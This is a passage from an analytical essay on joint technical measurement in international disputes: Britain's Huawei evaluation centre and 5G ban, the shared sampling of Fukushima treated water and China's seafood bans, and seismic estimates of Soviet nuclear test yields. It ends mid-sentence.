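The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, but GCHQ, and later the NCSC, directed its work. From 2014 a board supervised the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. The centre's staff, 39 people at the end of 2019, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters in China.

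In 2019 the centre evaluated 42 products and four larger installations that combined several products, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). It aimed to examine every relevant product in Britain at least once every two years. When it found a flaw, it told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. However, it could withhold details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei until the British side had dealt with the danger, as it did in 2019.

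The centre was therefore a strong form of joint measurement, and in 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in its owner's equipment to phone companies. Many of the flaws were elementary, such as default passwords. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) found "no material progress" on the problems raised the year before. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and phone companies had to take extraordinary measures to contain the risk. Huawei's repair introduced another major flaw. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering, but the board said this was only an initial budget for unspecified activities.

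The centre also struggled to show that the code it examined was the code running in British networks. A "build" turns the source code that programmers write into the binary, the version that a machine runs. If a laboratory can't rebuild the same binary from the source code, a clean review of the source code is weak evidence about the equipment on a phone mast. At the end of 2018 the centre was still checking four trial products, and it had concluded that Huawei's build process was too disorderly to do such checks on a useful scale. A year later it had matched eight builds, but each match was still a special project. Four phone companies were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one.

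British control of the tests removed most of the suspicion that somebody had faked them (s in the earlier formula). It improved the detection rate much less, because an inspector can miss a back door in a binary that nobody has matched to its source code.

The board concluded that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. It also reported that the NCSC did not believe the flaws came from interference by the Chinese state. The flaws resulted from poor engineering, and any attacker might exploit them.

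The board's members, including Huawei executives, agreed these reports unanimously, which makes the criticism hard to dismiss as British hostility. The board also called the discovery of so many flaws a sign that the system was working. That is partly fair, since Britain could only manage flaws it knew about. But the board could also have concluded that the system was working if the centre had found few flaws, so its claim is little evidence of whether Huawei's equipment was safe enough to use.

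### Planning for the worst

The NCSC classed Huawei as a "high-risk vendor" because Chinese law could oblige the company to act against Britain, because Chinese state hackers had attacked Britain, and because Huawei's engineering was poor. The NCSC still thought Britain could manage this risk. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Statement on 5G suppliers* summarised the NCSC's reasons in July 2019.

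The NCSC assumed that an attack could come from anywhere, including inside the network, and wanted the network designed so that no single action could disable it. A supplier's nationality matters less under that assumption than it might seem, and Russia had attacked British telecoms networks that contained no Russian equipment. The most sensitive functions needed strict protection, while others could carry more risk. Only Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei could supply Britain's 5G equipment, and excluding one would make the country more dependent on the other two and give them less reason to improve their security. Including a supplier with known faults could therefore make the network safer overall.

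Two parliamentary committees accepted the NCSC's estimate of the risk but warned that the political gain might still justify a ban. In July 2019 the Commons Science and Technology Committee told the government that it had found no technical grounds for excluding Huawei completely, though geopolitical or ethical concerns might justify doing so, according to Computer Weekly's *No technical grounds to ban Huawei, DCMS told*. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament called the NCSC's position "eminently sensible" but said that the choice was also a "geostrategic decision". It worried mainly about the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The committee did not think that Huawei could reach the channels through which the allies exchanged secrets, which would always be separate, but it thought that the allies might trust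 Britain less.

### The American dossier and the January decision

On 13 January 2020 an American delegation that included Matt Pottinger, President Trump's deputy national security adviser, met senior British ministers. The Americans said they had brought new technical information showing that the risks were harder to manage than Britain had thought, according to a news digest by CCAS. They told ministers that letting Huawei into the network would be "nothing short of madness".

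The US dossier on Huawei is not public. Silicon UK's *US Evidence Of Huawei Contained 'No Smoking Gun'* reports what the BBC's security correspondent heard about it from his sources. The dossier reportedly included allegations that serving Chinese intelligence officials worked for Huawei and that the company received state subsidies through the Chinese army. Its technical section challenged the British belief that keeping Huawei out of the network's core would contain the risk. Some of the technical material came from Britain's own evaluation centre. The feeling in London was that the Americans had produced no "smoking gun" and nothing substantially new.

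These sources may have had reason to play the dossier down, since it attacked British officials' own advice. But their claim that it recycled British findings is specific, and if it is true, those findings had a likelihood ratio of 1, because a government learns nothing when an ally sends back a finding it has already used to estimate the danger. The allegations about the Chinese state were also less damaging than they sound, because the NCSC's plan already assumed that China could give Huawei orders. Malcolm Turnbull, who was prime minister of Australia when it banned Huawei from 5G in 2018, thought Britain should ask whether it was facing a loaded gun instead of looking for a smoking one. His objection is sensible, but it concerns how much risk to accept, which no technical dossier can settle.

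Lord Darroch, a former British ambassador to Washington, later gave a similar account of a meeting in London. He recalled that the Americans had no compelling technical arguments against GCHQ's case and concluded that their case was really political.

On 28 January the government let Huawei in, under limits that the NCSC (2020) set out in advice to phone companies:

- High-risk vendors could not supply the core of a network or other sensitive functions, such as the systems that manage it or support lawful interception.
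- Elsewhere in a 5G network, they could supply at most 35% of the base stations and carry at most 35% of the traffic. A similar cap applied to fibre broadband.
- Phone companies could not use their equipment near certain sites important to national security, and could never use two high-risk vendors in one network.
- Phone companies could use a high-risk vendor only if the NCSC had designed, and was overseeing, a plan to contain the risks from that vendor. Only Huawei had such a plan.

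The NCSC chose 35% to balance the danger from a high-risk vendor against the danger of having too few suppliers. It said its advice formalised what it had long told phone companies, so the dossier is probably not the reason Huawei was kept out of the core. The UK Government described its dependence on high-risk vendors as a market failure and promised to work with allies on developing alternatives.

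### The sanctions of May 2020

Washington had already tried to cut off Huawei's supplies in May 2019 by putting the company on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign firm's access to American technology. The NCSC later explained that this had a limited effect on Britain. The restrictions generally covered only products with more than 25% American content, and Huawei had stockpiled the parts it needed and replaced many American components with chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. The NCSC took the restrictions into account in January 2020 and still thought it could manage the risk.

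On 15 May 2020 the United States made it illegal to supply Huawei with chips of its own design if controlled American technology had gone into the design or into the machines that made them. Suppliers could do so only with an American licence. The rule covered factories anywhere in the world, and almost every advanced chip factory depended on American tools, so Huawei could no longer get the replacement chips it had been relying on.

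The rule also stopped Huawei from sending the affected equipment or details of the designs to the laboratory in Banbury, because the laboratory was legally part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List too. The NCSC concluded that its plan for containing the risk was "not viable" while the restriction lasted, and began working with Huawei to make the laboratory a separate legal entity.

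### Four ways Huawei might have kept supplying Britain

The NCSC's analysis of July 2020 shows that moving the centre would not have been enough. The NCSC assumed that the move would succeed and saw four possibilities for what equipment Huawei could then sell.

Huawei had said that it would not ignore the American rules, and the British government and phone companies would not have accepted equipment made in breach of them. If Huawei ignored them anyway, Washington might issue a "denial order", as it had against ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer. That could stop Huawei from maintaining the equipment already in British networks.

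Huawei could buy standard processors from other companies. This would be easy for some products but would require a major redesign of the most important components. Engineers choose a product's hardware at the start of the design, and the NCSC considered it very risky to fit new chips into old designs. The centre's reports gave the NCSC no confidence that Huawei could do this safely. The US government could also block these purchases with a small change to its rules.

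Huawei or a partner could make chips without American technology, but would have to rebuild one of the world's most complex industries, including its design software and factory machines. The NCSC thought this would normally take decades. Even if Huawei managed it quickly, the NCSC would have had to assess products made with unknown tools under great time pressure. The centre, which already found skilled staff hard to recruit, would have had to examine those tools too, and the NCSC thought it might never gain confidence in the results.

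Finally, the United States could lift or ease the sanctions, but the NCSC thought this unlikely. It expected Washington to keep changing the rules until they worked.

The NCSC therefore removed new Huawei equipment from its plan, except equipment for fibre broadband. Under the January advice, phone companies could not use equipment that the plan did not cover, so the decision amounted to a ban. The NCSC admitted that the American rule was complex and that it could not say exactly when Huawei's supplies would fail, but it estimated three to 12 months. Victor Zhang, a Huawei executive, told a House of Commons committee that the effect was unclear and would take a long time to evaluate. The NCSC answered that phone companies were already making long-term purchases based on the January advice and might be unable to replace or upgrade the equipment later.

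The NCSC's reasoning was largely a forecast about American policy and Huawei's engineering, and there was no redesigned product to test. *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* (2020) described the reasoning as a mixture of rigour and improvisation. The NCSC's verdict on Huawei's engineering rested on much firmer evidence from years of inspections.

### Where ministers went further than the published advice

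Ministers announced their decision on 14 July, after a meeting of the National Security Council. Phone companies could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Ministers presented this as the result of the NCSC's assessment, but the order was stricter than the NCSC's published advice.

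| Huawei equipment | NCSC advice, July 2020 | Ministers' decision, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New 5G equipment, redesigned because of the sanctions | Do not use | No purchases after 2020 |
| New 5G equipment made to the old designs | Allowed within the January limits | No purchases after 2020 |
| 5G equipment already installed | Allowed within the January limits | Remove by the end of 2027 |
| Fibre broadband equipment | Allowed for a short transition | Outside the 5G ban |

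Huawei had offered to set aside enough existing stock to supply two British phone companies for five years. The NCSC's plan still covered that kind of equipment, so by banning old designs, ministers ruled out purchases that the published advice would have allowed.

The NCSC had also considered removing Huawei equipment from all British networks, fixed and mobile, and concluded that the disruption would be far more dangerous than leaving it in place. The ministers' order was narrower and gave phone companies more than seven years, so it did not contradict that conclusion. But the published analysis did not recommend removing working 5G equipment. In case Washington stopped Huawei from repairing it, the NCSC recommended developing the ability to maintain it in Britain. Alan Woodward, a professor of cyber security quoted by the New Statesman, pointed out that the evaluation centre had already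 vetted the installed equipment.

Ministers may have had sound reasons for ordering the removal of installed equipment. Spare parts would eventually run out, and a single deadline was easier to enforce than a rule that depended on when a circuit board was designed. But the technical evidence explains this order less well than it explains the rest of the decision.

### Sanctions, Washington or the back benches

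The government's own explanation was that the facts had changed. Downing Street insiders called the May sanctions a "game changer", according to The Canary (2020), and the NCSC's technical director, Ian Levy, expected the redesigned products to have more security and reliability problems. The Defence Committee supported this account in *The Security of 5G* (2020), finding that the risk from Huawei had been significant but manageable before the sanctions, and that banning its future products afterwards was the correct technical decision.

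The exception for fibre broadband is good evidence for this reading. The NCSC recommended against using Huawei's redesigned 5G equipment because Nokia and Ericsson could supply alternatives. For fibre, Nokia was the only other established supplier, and the NCSC judged that relying on one company would be worse than keeping Huawei for a while. A government that only wanted to please Washington would have had less reason to make that distinction, although the dispute was about 5G and few of Huawei's critics were likely to notice the fibre exception.

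Others thought that Britain had given in to the United States. The Express Tribune's *UK banned Huawei because of 'US pressure'* reports that Vince Cable, business secretary from 2010 to 2015, said Britain imposed the ban "because the Americans told us we should do it" and that it had nothing to do with national security. He recalled repeated assurances from the intelligence services that Huawei posed no risk. But those assurances came before the evaluation centre's worst findings, and Cable, who had been out of office for five years, was in no position to know what the NCSC told ministers in 2020.

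Better evidence comes from an Observer report, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2020), that the government had privately told Huawei the ban was partly "geopolitical" and had given the impression that it might reconsider if Trump lost the election that November. If so, ministers did not regard the NCSC's assessment as the whole reason. But the officials may have been softening the news for a company whose help they still needed to maintain the networks. Bloomberg noted that the Observer did not say how it had obtained the information. Trump claimed credit for the decision, but he had reason to do so whatever its cause.

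Britain kept the ban after Trump lost the 2020 election, but the American sanctions on Huawei also stayed in place, so both explanations predicted this outcome.

The remaining explanation is pressure from the governing Conservative Party's own MPs. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, opened a debate on Huawei's security implications on 4 March 2020 (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 4th March 2020*, 2020). Meyer (2020) wrote in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* that the government had given in to both the United States and many of its own MPs. According to a Financial Times comment quoted by the New Statesman, the security assessment had changed because the facts had changed, and its conclusion helped the prime minister, Boris Johnson, because it suited his MPs.

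Relations with China were also getting worse. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong at the end of June. Telecoms Tech News (2020) reported that by 6 July Johnson had ordered plans to end the use of Huawei in 5G by 2023, because of events in Hong Kong and China's handling of the coronavirus. Barber (2020), in *UK's Huawei ban opens new front in US-China trade war*, attributed the reversal to pressure from Trump and to China's own actions.

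Under the decision rule, either explanation can lead to the same ban, so the outcome alone can't distinguish between them. In the earlier example of admission with conditions (V = 8, H = 30, B = 2), the threshold was 0.2, just high enough to let the product in. If sanctions make the supplier less reliable and cut the benefit to 5, the threshold falls to (5 − 2)/30 = 0.1, and the government bans the product. If the benefit instead stays at 8 but angry allies and MPs raise the political gain from a ban to 5, the threshold is (8 − 5)/30, also 0.1. In 2020 the government faced both the sanctions and the pressure from allies and MPs at the same time.

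Still, Britain resisted pressure from the United States and some of the same MPs in January, despite American threats to intelligence sharing, which suggests that pressure at that level was not enough to bring about a ban. The sanctions alone would probably have ended purchases of redesigned 5G equipment, since the NCSC's argument against it did not depend on anyone in London wanting a ban. Politics probably had more influence on the ban on old stock and on the order to remove equipment that phone companies had already installed.

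The Defence Committee thought ministers should have paid more attention to politics and begun removing Huawei before the sanctions, because of the potential damage to key alliances. Its report also recommended removing Chinese companies only when the risk was "demonstrable". These positions are compatible only if a risk to an alliance counts as a demonstrable risk, which is a very different standard from the one the evaluation centre applied.

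### Expert opinion on both sides of the Commons

Two researchers analysed the 2019 and 2020 debates on Huawei in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, and found that both sides cited technical experts. MPs who wanted a ban cited expertise that already existed or came from outside the government, while ministers cited their in-house experts. In May 2019, for example, the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat asked why the prime minister was ignoring the advice of America's National Security Agency and its Australian counterpart. Ministers replied with the National Cyber Security Centre's assessments and presented the question as a technical one that their specialists had answered.

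Both sides used expertise to support a position, in Boswell's terms. The American case did not persuade the government's specialists, but the American and Australian assessments still had an effect in Britain because they gave MPs something authoritative to quote. Weiss would have predicted this of research that partisans were ready to fight for. The study can't show whether the experts persuaded anybody, because it examined what politicians said in public and not how they reached their views.

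Relying on the NCSC also limited what ministers could do later. They had defended Huawei's role by saying that the NCSC could manage the risk. Once the NCSC said it could not do so for new equipment, ministers who still wanted Huawei would have had to reject the advice they had relied on.

### Why a sanction worked where a dossier had failed

The dossier and the sanctions had the same aim in Britain but affected different parts of the British reasoning. The dossier was meant to persuade the NCSC that Huawei was more dangerous than it thought. An ally could add little, because the NCSC had its own laboratory, knew Huawei's faults in detail and had planned on the assumption that the company might turn hostile. The sanctions, which required no persuasion, made Huawei's future supplies unreliable and its future products unfamiliar, and obstructed the laboratory. The NCSC then applied the same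 method to these new facts and reached a different conclusion.

The United States succeeded through its control over chip-making technology, not through its evidence. Few countries could exert similar control over any product. But technical assessment still mattered to the result. Because the NCSC had explained what its January advice depended on, readers can trace which of those conditions the sanctions removed and see that the advice on installed equipment stayed the same.

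The episode also revealed a weakness in the British form of joint measurement. Britain and Huawei had agreed on staff, vetting, audits and reporting, but the centre also needed a third country to let equipment and designs reach it. The centre continued to work, but by the time its oversight board reported on 2020, the ministers' decision no longer depended on how much Huawei had improved. According to Capacity, the board found "no overall improvement" over the year in meeting the standards the NCSC expected, while Huawei pointed to passages that credited it with "sustained progress".

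## The Fukushima water release and China's seafood ban

Chinese experts helped test the water that Japan releases from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and Beijing announced that they had found nothing abnormal. China then reopened its market to most Japanese seafood but closed it again within five months. The technical question was much simpler than the one about Huawei, because any competent laboratory can measure the radioactive material in a water sample.

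### What Japan releases

Three of the plant's reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), still cools the melted fuel with water, which picks up radioactive material. A treatment system called ALPS removes most of the contamination but leaves tritium, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima water release is safe, IAEA concludes* (2023). Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water itself, so filters can't easily remove it. Traces of other radioactive substances also remain, and Japan requires these to be below its safety limits before TEPCO dilutes the water with seawater. TEPCO then releases the diluted water about a kilometre offshore.

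The table compares tritium levels with the limits, in becquerels per litre. One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.

| Water or limit | Tritium (becquerels per litre) |
|---|---|
| Treated water before dilution, five batches, June 2024 to March 2025 | 170,000 to 310,000 |
| Japan's legal limit for release | 60,000 |
| World Health Organization guideline for drinking water | 10,000 |
| TEPCO's own limit after dilution | 1,500 |
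| Diluted water, 24th batch, autumn 2026 | 159 to 232 |
| Seawater about 3 km from the plant, October 2024 | 0.154 |
| Seawater about 500 m from the plant, September 2025 | 0.099 |

The figures before dilution come from TEPCO (2025). Those for the 24th batch come from a South Korean government briefing cited in the Pressian commentary *누가 바다의 방사능을 측정하는가* ("Who measures the sea's radioactivity?"). That batch held about 1.2 trillion becquerels of tritium in 7,852 cubic metres of water, or roughly 153,000 becquerels per litre, so TEPCO must have diluted it between 660 and 960 times. Without dilution, all of these batches would have exceeded Japan's legal limit. Dilution lowers the concentration of tritium but not the total amount, so some critics care more about the total.

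The releases began on 24 August 2023, and TEPCO finished the 25th on 13 November 2026, according to *TEPCO Completes 7th Treated Water Release for FY 2026* (2026). TEPCO had released about 173,000 tonnes in the first three years and still had about 1.235 million tonnes in its tanks, according to Xinhua's *Japan begins 23rd release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026). At this fiscal year's planned rate of 62,400 tonnes, emptying the tanks would take about 20 years, and longer if more water accumulates.

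### What Japan asked the IAEA to review

Japan decided in April 2021 to release the water into the sea, and only then asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, to review the plan's safety. The IAEA set up a task force of its own staff and experts from 11 countries, including China, South Korea and Russia, who did not represent their governments. In July 2023 the agency concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment".

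The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the report "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of Japan's plan to release the water, which he described as a national decision, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association.

China banned all Japanese seafood on the day the release began. Its experts had served on the task force, but their participation evidently either did not persuade Beijing or did not matter to it.

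### How the shared sampling works

The IAEA has monitored the release since it began. Its task force made five review missions between October 2023 and December 2025 and each time found nothing inconsistent with the safety standards. Agency staff at the plant also check the tritium level before and during each release.

A second kind of check compares results from different laboratories. In June 2024, TEPCO's staff took water from a group of tanks at the plant while the IAEA watched. TEPCO, the IAEA, and laboratories in China, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States each analysed it. The IAEA's *Third Interlaboratory Comparison on the Determination of Radionuclides in ALPS Treated Water* (2025) found that TEPCO's results were accurate and that its methods could detect every substance on its list at less than 1% of the legal limit.

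A Chinese laboratory was already analysing the water before China agreed to relax its ban, but TEPCO had drawn the samples. In September 2024 Japan and the IAEA agreed on "additional measures" that let foreign experts take part in sampling the water in the tanks before dilution, the diluted water before release, and the sea and its fish afterwards. The same month, China agreed with Japan to join the monitoring.

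In the first round, on 15 October 2024, a boat collected surface seawater about 3 km from the plant. The crew filled a 400-litre container, then filled each laboratory's bottles from its valves, recording the order, valve and recipient for each bottle. Experts from the foreign laboratories could fill their own bottles. Eight laboratories, four of them Japanese, measured tritium, strontium-90 and caesium-137.

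The IAEA combined the results for each substance into a weighted average called the reference value. It then scored each laboratory by dividing the difference between its result and the reference value by the uncertainty of that difference. A score above 3 or below -3 counted as disagreement. Chance alone should produce such a score about three times in a thousand.

Of the 20 results that the agency could score, 19 agreed. The exception was the Chinese laboratory's figure for caesium-137, which was 27% above the reference value and scored 3.7. The IAEA's *"Additional Measures" for Independent Sampling and Analysis* (2025) called the difference modest and said it did not reduce confidence in the laboratory.

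Ten laboratories took part in September 2025, and this time the programme included fish. An article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致 ロシアの1機関はトリチウムで外れ値* (2026), reports that 27 of the 28 scored results agreed. The exception was Moscow University's tritium figure for seawater, 3.33 becquerels per litre, about 34 times the reference value. The IAEA left it out of the average and asked the university to check its method. Even if correct, the figure would be about one three-thousandth of the drinking water guideline.

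The fish result is the most relevant to a seafood ban. Seven laboratories measured caesium-137 in flounder caught near the plant and found between 0.308 and 0.355 becquerels per kilogram. The Chinese laboratory found 0.341. Japan's limit for radioactive caesium in ordinary food is 100 becquerels per kilogram.

The laboratories' agreement on tritium in seawater is weaker evidence of their precision than their agreement on the fish, because there was so little tritium to measure. In October 2024 the figures that agreed ranged from 0.111 to 0.24. In September 2025 the Chinese, South Korean and Swiss laboratories could not detect any, so the Chinese result shows only that the level was below 0.2. These measurements are still precise enough to show that the levels were far below the limit of 1,500. The two outliers are mildly reassuring, since they make it less likely that the laboratories had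 settled on their figures together.

### The ban, the reopening and the second ban

| Date | Evidence | China's decision |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2023 | IAEA concludes that the release will have a negligible effect | Bans all Japanese seafood on 24 August |
| September and October 2024 | China agrees to join the sampling, and its experts take part in the first round | Keeps the ban |
| April 2025 | China announces that its samples from February are normal | Keeps the ban |
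| May and June 2025 | IAEA publishes the results of the first round | Reopens to seafood from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures |
| October and early November 2025 | IAEA publishes two more sets of consistent results | First scallops arrive |
| 19 November 2025 | No abnormal result | Suspends imports again |
| October and November 2026 | IAEA publishes two more sets of consistent results | Keeps the suspension |

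China only partly reopened its market to Japanese seafood in June 2025. It kept the ban on food from ten prefectures, including Fukushima and Tokyo, that it had imposed after the 2011 accident. Companies in the other 37 prefectures had to register their export facilities again. By mid-November, China had re-registered three of the 697 facilities that had applied, according to Adnkronos' *China to Suspend Japanese Fishery Imports Again* (2025), which carried a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji.

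In early November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law could allow it to use force alongside an ally. China claims Taiwan as its territory and demanded that she withdraw the remark. On 19 November China told Japan through diplomatic channels that it would stop accepting applications for registration because screening would take too long. Caixin Global's *China Halts Japanese Seafood Imports Amid Diplomatic Row* lists other steps Beijing took within days, such as warning against travel to Japan and postponing Japanese films.

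The suspension was politically driven, according to the timing test. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson gave two reasons for it: Takaichi's remarks and missing documents guaranteeing the seafood's quality and safety. Some of the 694 waiting applications may well have been incomplete, but that would be a reason to reject those applications, not to stop accepting new ones, and it can't explain the action against the films. The Nation's *China uses its Japan fisheries import ban as diplomatic card* reports that the spokesperson also said Japanese seafood would have no market in China even if imports resumed, an objection that no laboratory result could address.

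In terms of the decision rule, the sampling had made the probability of danger (p) very small, and Takaichi's remarks raised the political gain from a ban (B). The benefit of admitting the product (V) was probably also small, since Chinese consumers can buy scallops from elsewhere. The Straits Times' *China-bound exports of Japanese sake, food items delayed amid row* cites one source familiar with relations between the two countries, who said that Beijing had chosen measures that would not hurt its own economy. When V is small, a modest rise in B is enough to lead a government to ban the product whatever the evidence shows.

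Japanese fishermen lost more. Abalone from Iwate, north of Fukushima, sold for 120,000 to 140,000 yen per 10 kg before the release and for as little as 60,000 yen in 2025, according to The Star's *Safety tests clear Fukushima seafood, but bans persist*. By August 2026 TEPCO had paid 96.7 billion yen in compensation for what it calls "damage caused by harmful rumours".

The suspension was still in place a year later. Takaichi and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, shook hands at the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 but held no talks. The Straits Times' *China's Xi shakes hands with Takaichi as ties remain strained* reported that she had still not retracted her remarks. Anews' *Chinese, Japanese leaders shake hands at APEC summit amid soured ties* (2026) still listed the seafood restrictions among Beijing's responses to those remarks.

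### China's objections

The second ban doesn't show that China's objections to the release were insincere. Some of them are reasonable, although they are better reasons for continued monitoring than for a seafood ban.

China objected in 2023 that the IAEA's mandate was too narrow, because Japan had asked the agency to assess only the option it had already chosen. The order of events supports this objection. The agency compared Japan's plan with its safety standards and did not assess whether storing the water for longer or disposing of it another way would have been better. Grossi effectively conceded this limitation in his description of the report.

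The objection concerns whether Japan should have released the water, but an importing government has to decide whether the fish is safe to eat. It can answer that question from the flounder results, however Japan reached its decision. A government might still ban the fish to punish Japan for the decision, but the ban would then be a sanction, and the government should defend it as one.

China's other main objection is that one clean result cannot guarantee future safety. Its foreign ministry made this point in April 2025 when it announced that the February samples were normal. It also repeated its opposition to the release and its demand for long-term independent monitoring, according to Pressian. The objection is sound, because the release may last for decades. The IAEA also accepted in 2023 that it would have to revisit many of its technical findings once the releases began.

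By October 2026 the additional measures had provided 12 rounds of sampling, which meets much of the demand. But the IAEA took more than 13 months to publish the results from the September 2025 samples, so a government that wanted early warning of a leak would have to rely on TEPCO's measurements and the agency's staff at the plant. A government that insists on a guarantee about the future can keep its ban forever. It would make more sense to keep sampling and allow imports until a result exceeds a limit.

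Critics also distrust TEPCO, which ran the plant during the accident and now both releases the water and measures it. Pressian points out that in 2015 the company and the Japanese government promised not to dispose of the water without the understanding of those affected, and that the release went ahead while the fishing industry still opposed it. In September 2026 the Science Council of Japan accepted that the radiological impact so far was low, but found it hard to call the consensus-building process a success. The laboratory comparisons are a good answer to doubts about TEPCO's figures, but they do little to reassure people who feel that the company broke a promise.

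Japan objects to the term "nuclear-contaminated water", which Chinese state media still use. In *More than 3 years have passed since the commencement of the discharge* (2026), the Consulate-General of Japan in Hong Kong called the phrase inappropriate, saying that the treatment removes most of the contamination and that the IAEA calls it "ALPS treated water".

### Governments that lifted their restrictions

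Many governments restricted Japanese food after the 2011 accident and later dropped the restrictions without shared sampling of the released water. The United States did so in 2021, Britain in 2022, and the European Union in August 2023, three weeks before the release began. The EU relied on years of ordinary food tests. Britain also welcomed the IAEA's report within days, and the Foreign Office's *IAEA Report on the Fukushima Daiichi ALPS Treated Water Discharge* (2023) treated it as showing that Japan's plans were safe.

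All of these governments were friendly to Japan. Good food test results and good relations both favoured lifting the restrictions, so we can't tell from these cases which of the two mattered. In an extreme example, Taiwan lifted its last restrictions in November 2025, within days of China's second ban, when buying Japanese seafood had become a way of showing support for Takaichi.

Russian laboratories have taken part in the shared sampling since April 2025, and their results have not contradicted the others, apart from the one tritium figure. But Russia still bans all Japanese seafood, according to The Star. Hong Kong and Macao, which are part of China but run their own food controls, still ban seafood from the ten prefectures, although Japan's consulate says their inspections have found nothing above the limits.

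Taking part in the measurements was neither necessary nor sufficient for lifting a ban, since friendly governments lifted theirs without taking part and Russia kept its ban after doing so.

### What the shared sampling achieved

China's is the only government that the sampling may have influenced. It kept its ban for almost two years despite the IAEA's conclusions, then reopened its market less than three months after announcing its own results. Those results added little to what the agency had already found. The main difference was that Chinese experts had helped to collect the samples. This fits the earlier prediction that the source of a test should matter more than its precision.

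Beijing also didn't wait for the IAEA to confirm its findings. The agency published its comparison of the February tank samples in October 2025, according to *The IAEA Published Reports on the Analytical Results of Additional Measures* (2025), a press release from Japan's economy ministry (METI). By then the market had been open for three months.

However, relations were also improving at the time. Under Takaichi's predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba, the two governments agreed that China would remove its restrictions completely, and they began talks on Japanese beef. Beijing may have wanted to reopen its market anyway. If so, the sampling still helped. Beijing had called the water dangerous for two years and needed a reason to resume seafood imports, and its own scientists' findings were easier to present at home than a wish for better relations.

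The sampling may also have changed how Beijing could justify its restrictions later. In 2023 it defended the ban by pointing to the contaminated water. In November 2025, after its own experts had found nothing abnormal, its spokesperson talked about Takaichi and missing documents instead. This made the political motive much easier to see, but it didn't help exporters sell their scallops.

The arrangement did not oblige China to keep its market open. The two governments had agreed that China would adjust its ban based on scientific evidence, but not how many clean samples would end the ban or what reading would justify bringing it back. They could have decided that imports would continue by default unless a shared sample exceeded an agreed limit. China could have broken that rule too, but it would have had to do so openly, whereas it brought back the ban by no longer processing forms.

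Technical cooperation continued after China imposed its second ban. A Chinese expert took part in the IAEA's review mission in December 2025, less than a month after the ban, according to METI's *The IAEA Published a Report on its Fifth Review Mission* (2026), and Chinese specialists were still collecting samples at the plant in October 2026. The Nation, drawing on Jiji, notes that China usually lifts such restrictions after the exporting country changes its government. If Japan's government changes and China lifts the ban, Beijing could cite several years of results from its own laboratories.

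## Nuclear test limits and the Boeing 737 MAX

Clean samples did not keep China's market open to Japanese seafood, but new measurements helped change government decisions in two other disputes. The United States spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of nuclear tests above a treaty limit, then dropped the charge and ratified the treaty. In March 2019 Canada and the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX a day after saying that they had no basis for doing so. Although the test limit was part of an arms treaty, Washington faced a regulator's problem because it had to judge foreign explosions that it could measure only from a distance.

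### How seismologists estimate the size of an explosion

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight accidental breaches a year. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976.

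The United States checked Soviet tests with seismic stations outside the Soviet Union. An underground explosion sends out P waves, compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the height of the largest P wave, A, and the duration of one cycle, T, and calculate a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + C

The logarithm is to base 10, and C corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. Seismologists average the magnitudes from many stations and convert the result into a yield, Y, by comparing it with past explosions of known size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada:

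log Y = 1.25m − 4.95

Under the formula for Nevada, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 5.7. Because the scale is logarithmic, overestimating the magnitude by 0.1 raises the yield estimate by a third. The largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, reached a magnitude of 6.2 a few years after 1976. The Nevada formula gives a yield of about 630 kilotons for that magnitude, more than four times the limit.

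The formula overestimated the yield of Soviet tests because the rock under the two sites differs. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep beneath it is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of a P wave. Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, stands on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal there, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains.

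American scientists had seen the effect by the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. The remedy is to subtract a correction from the magnitude before converting it. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, the choice of correction makes an enormous difference:

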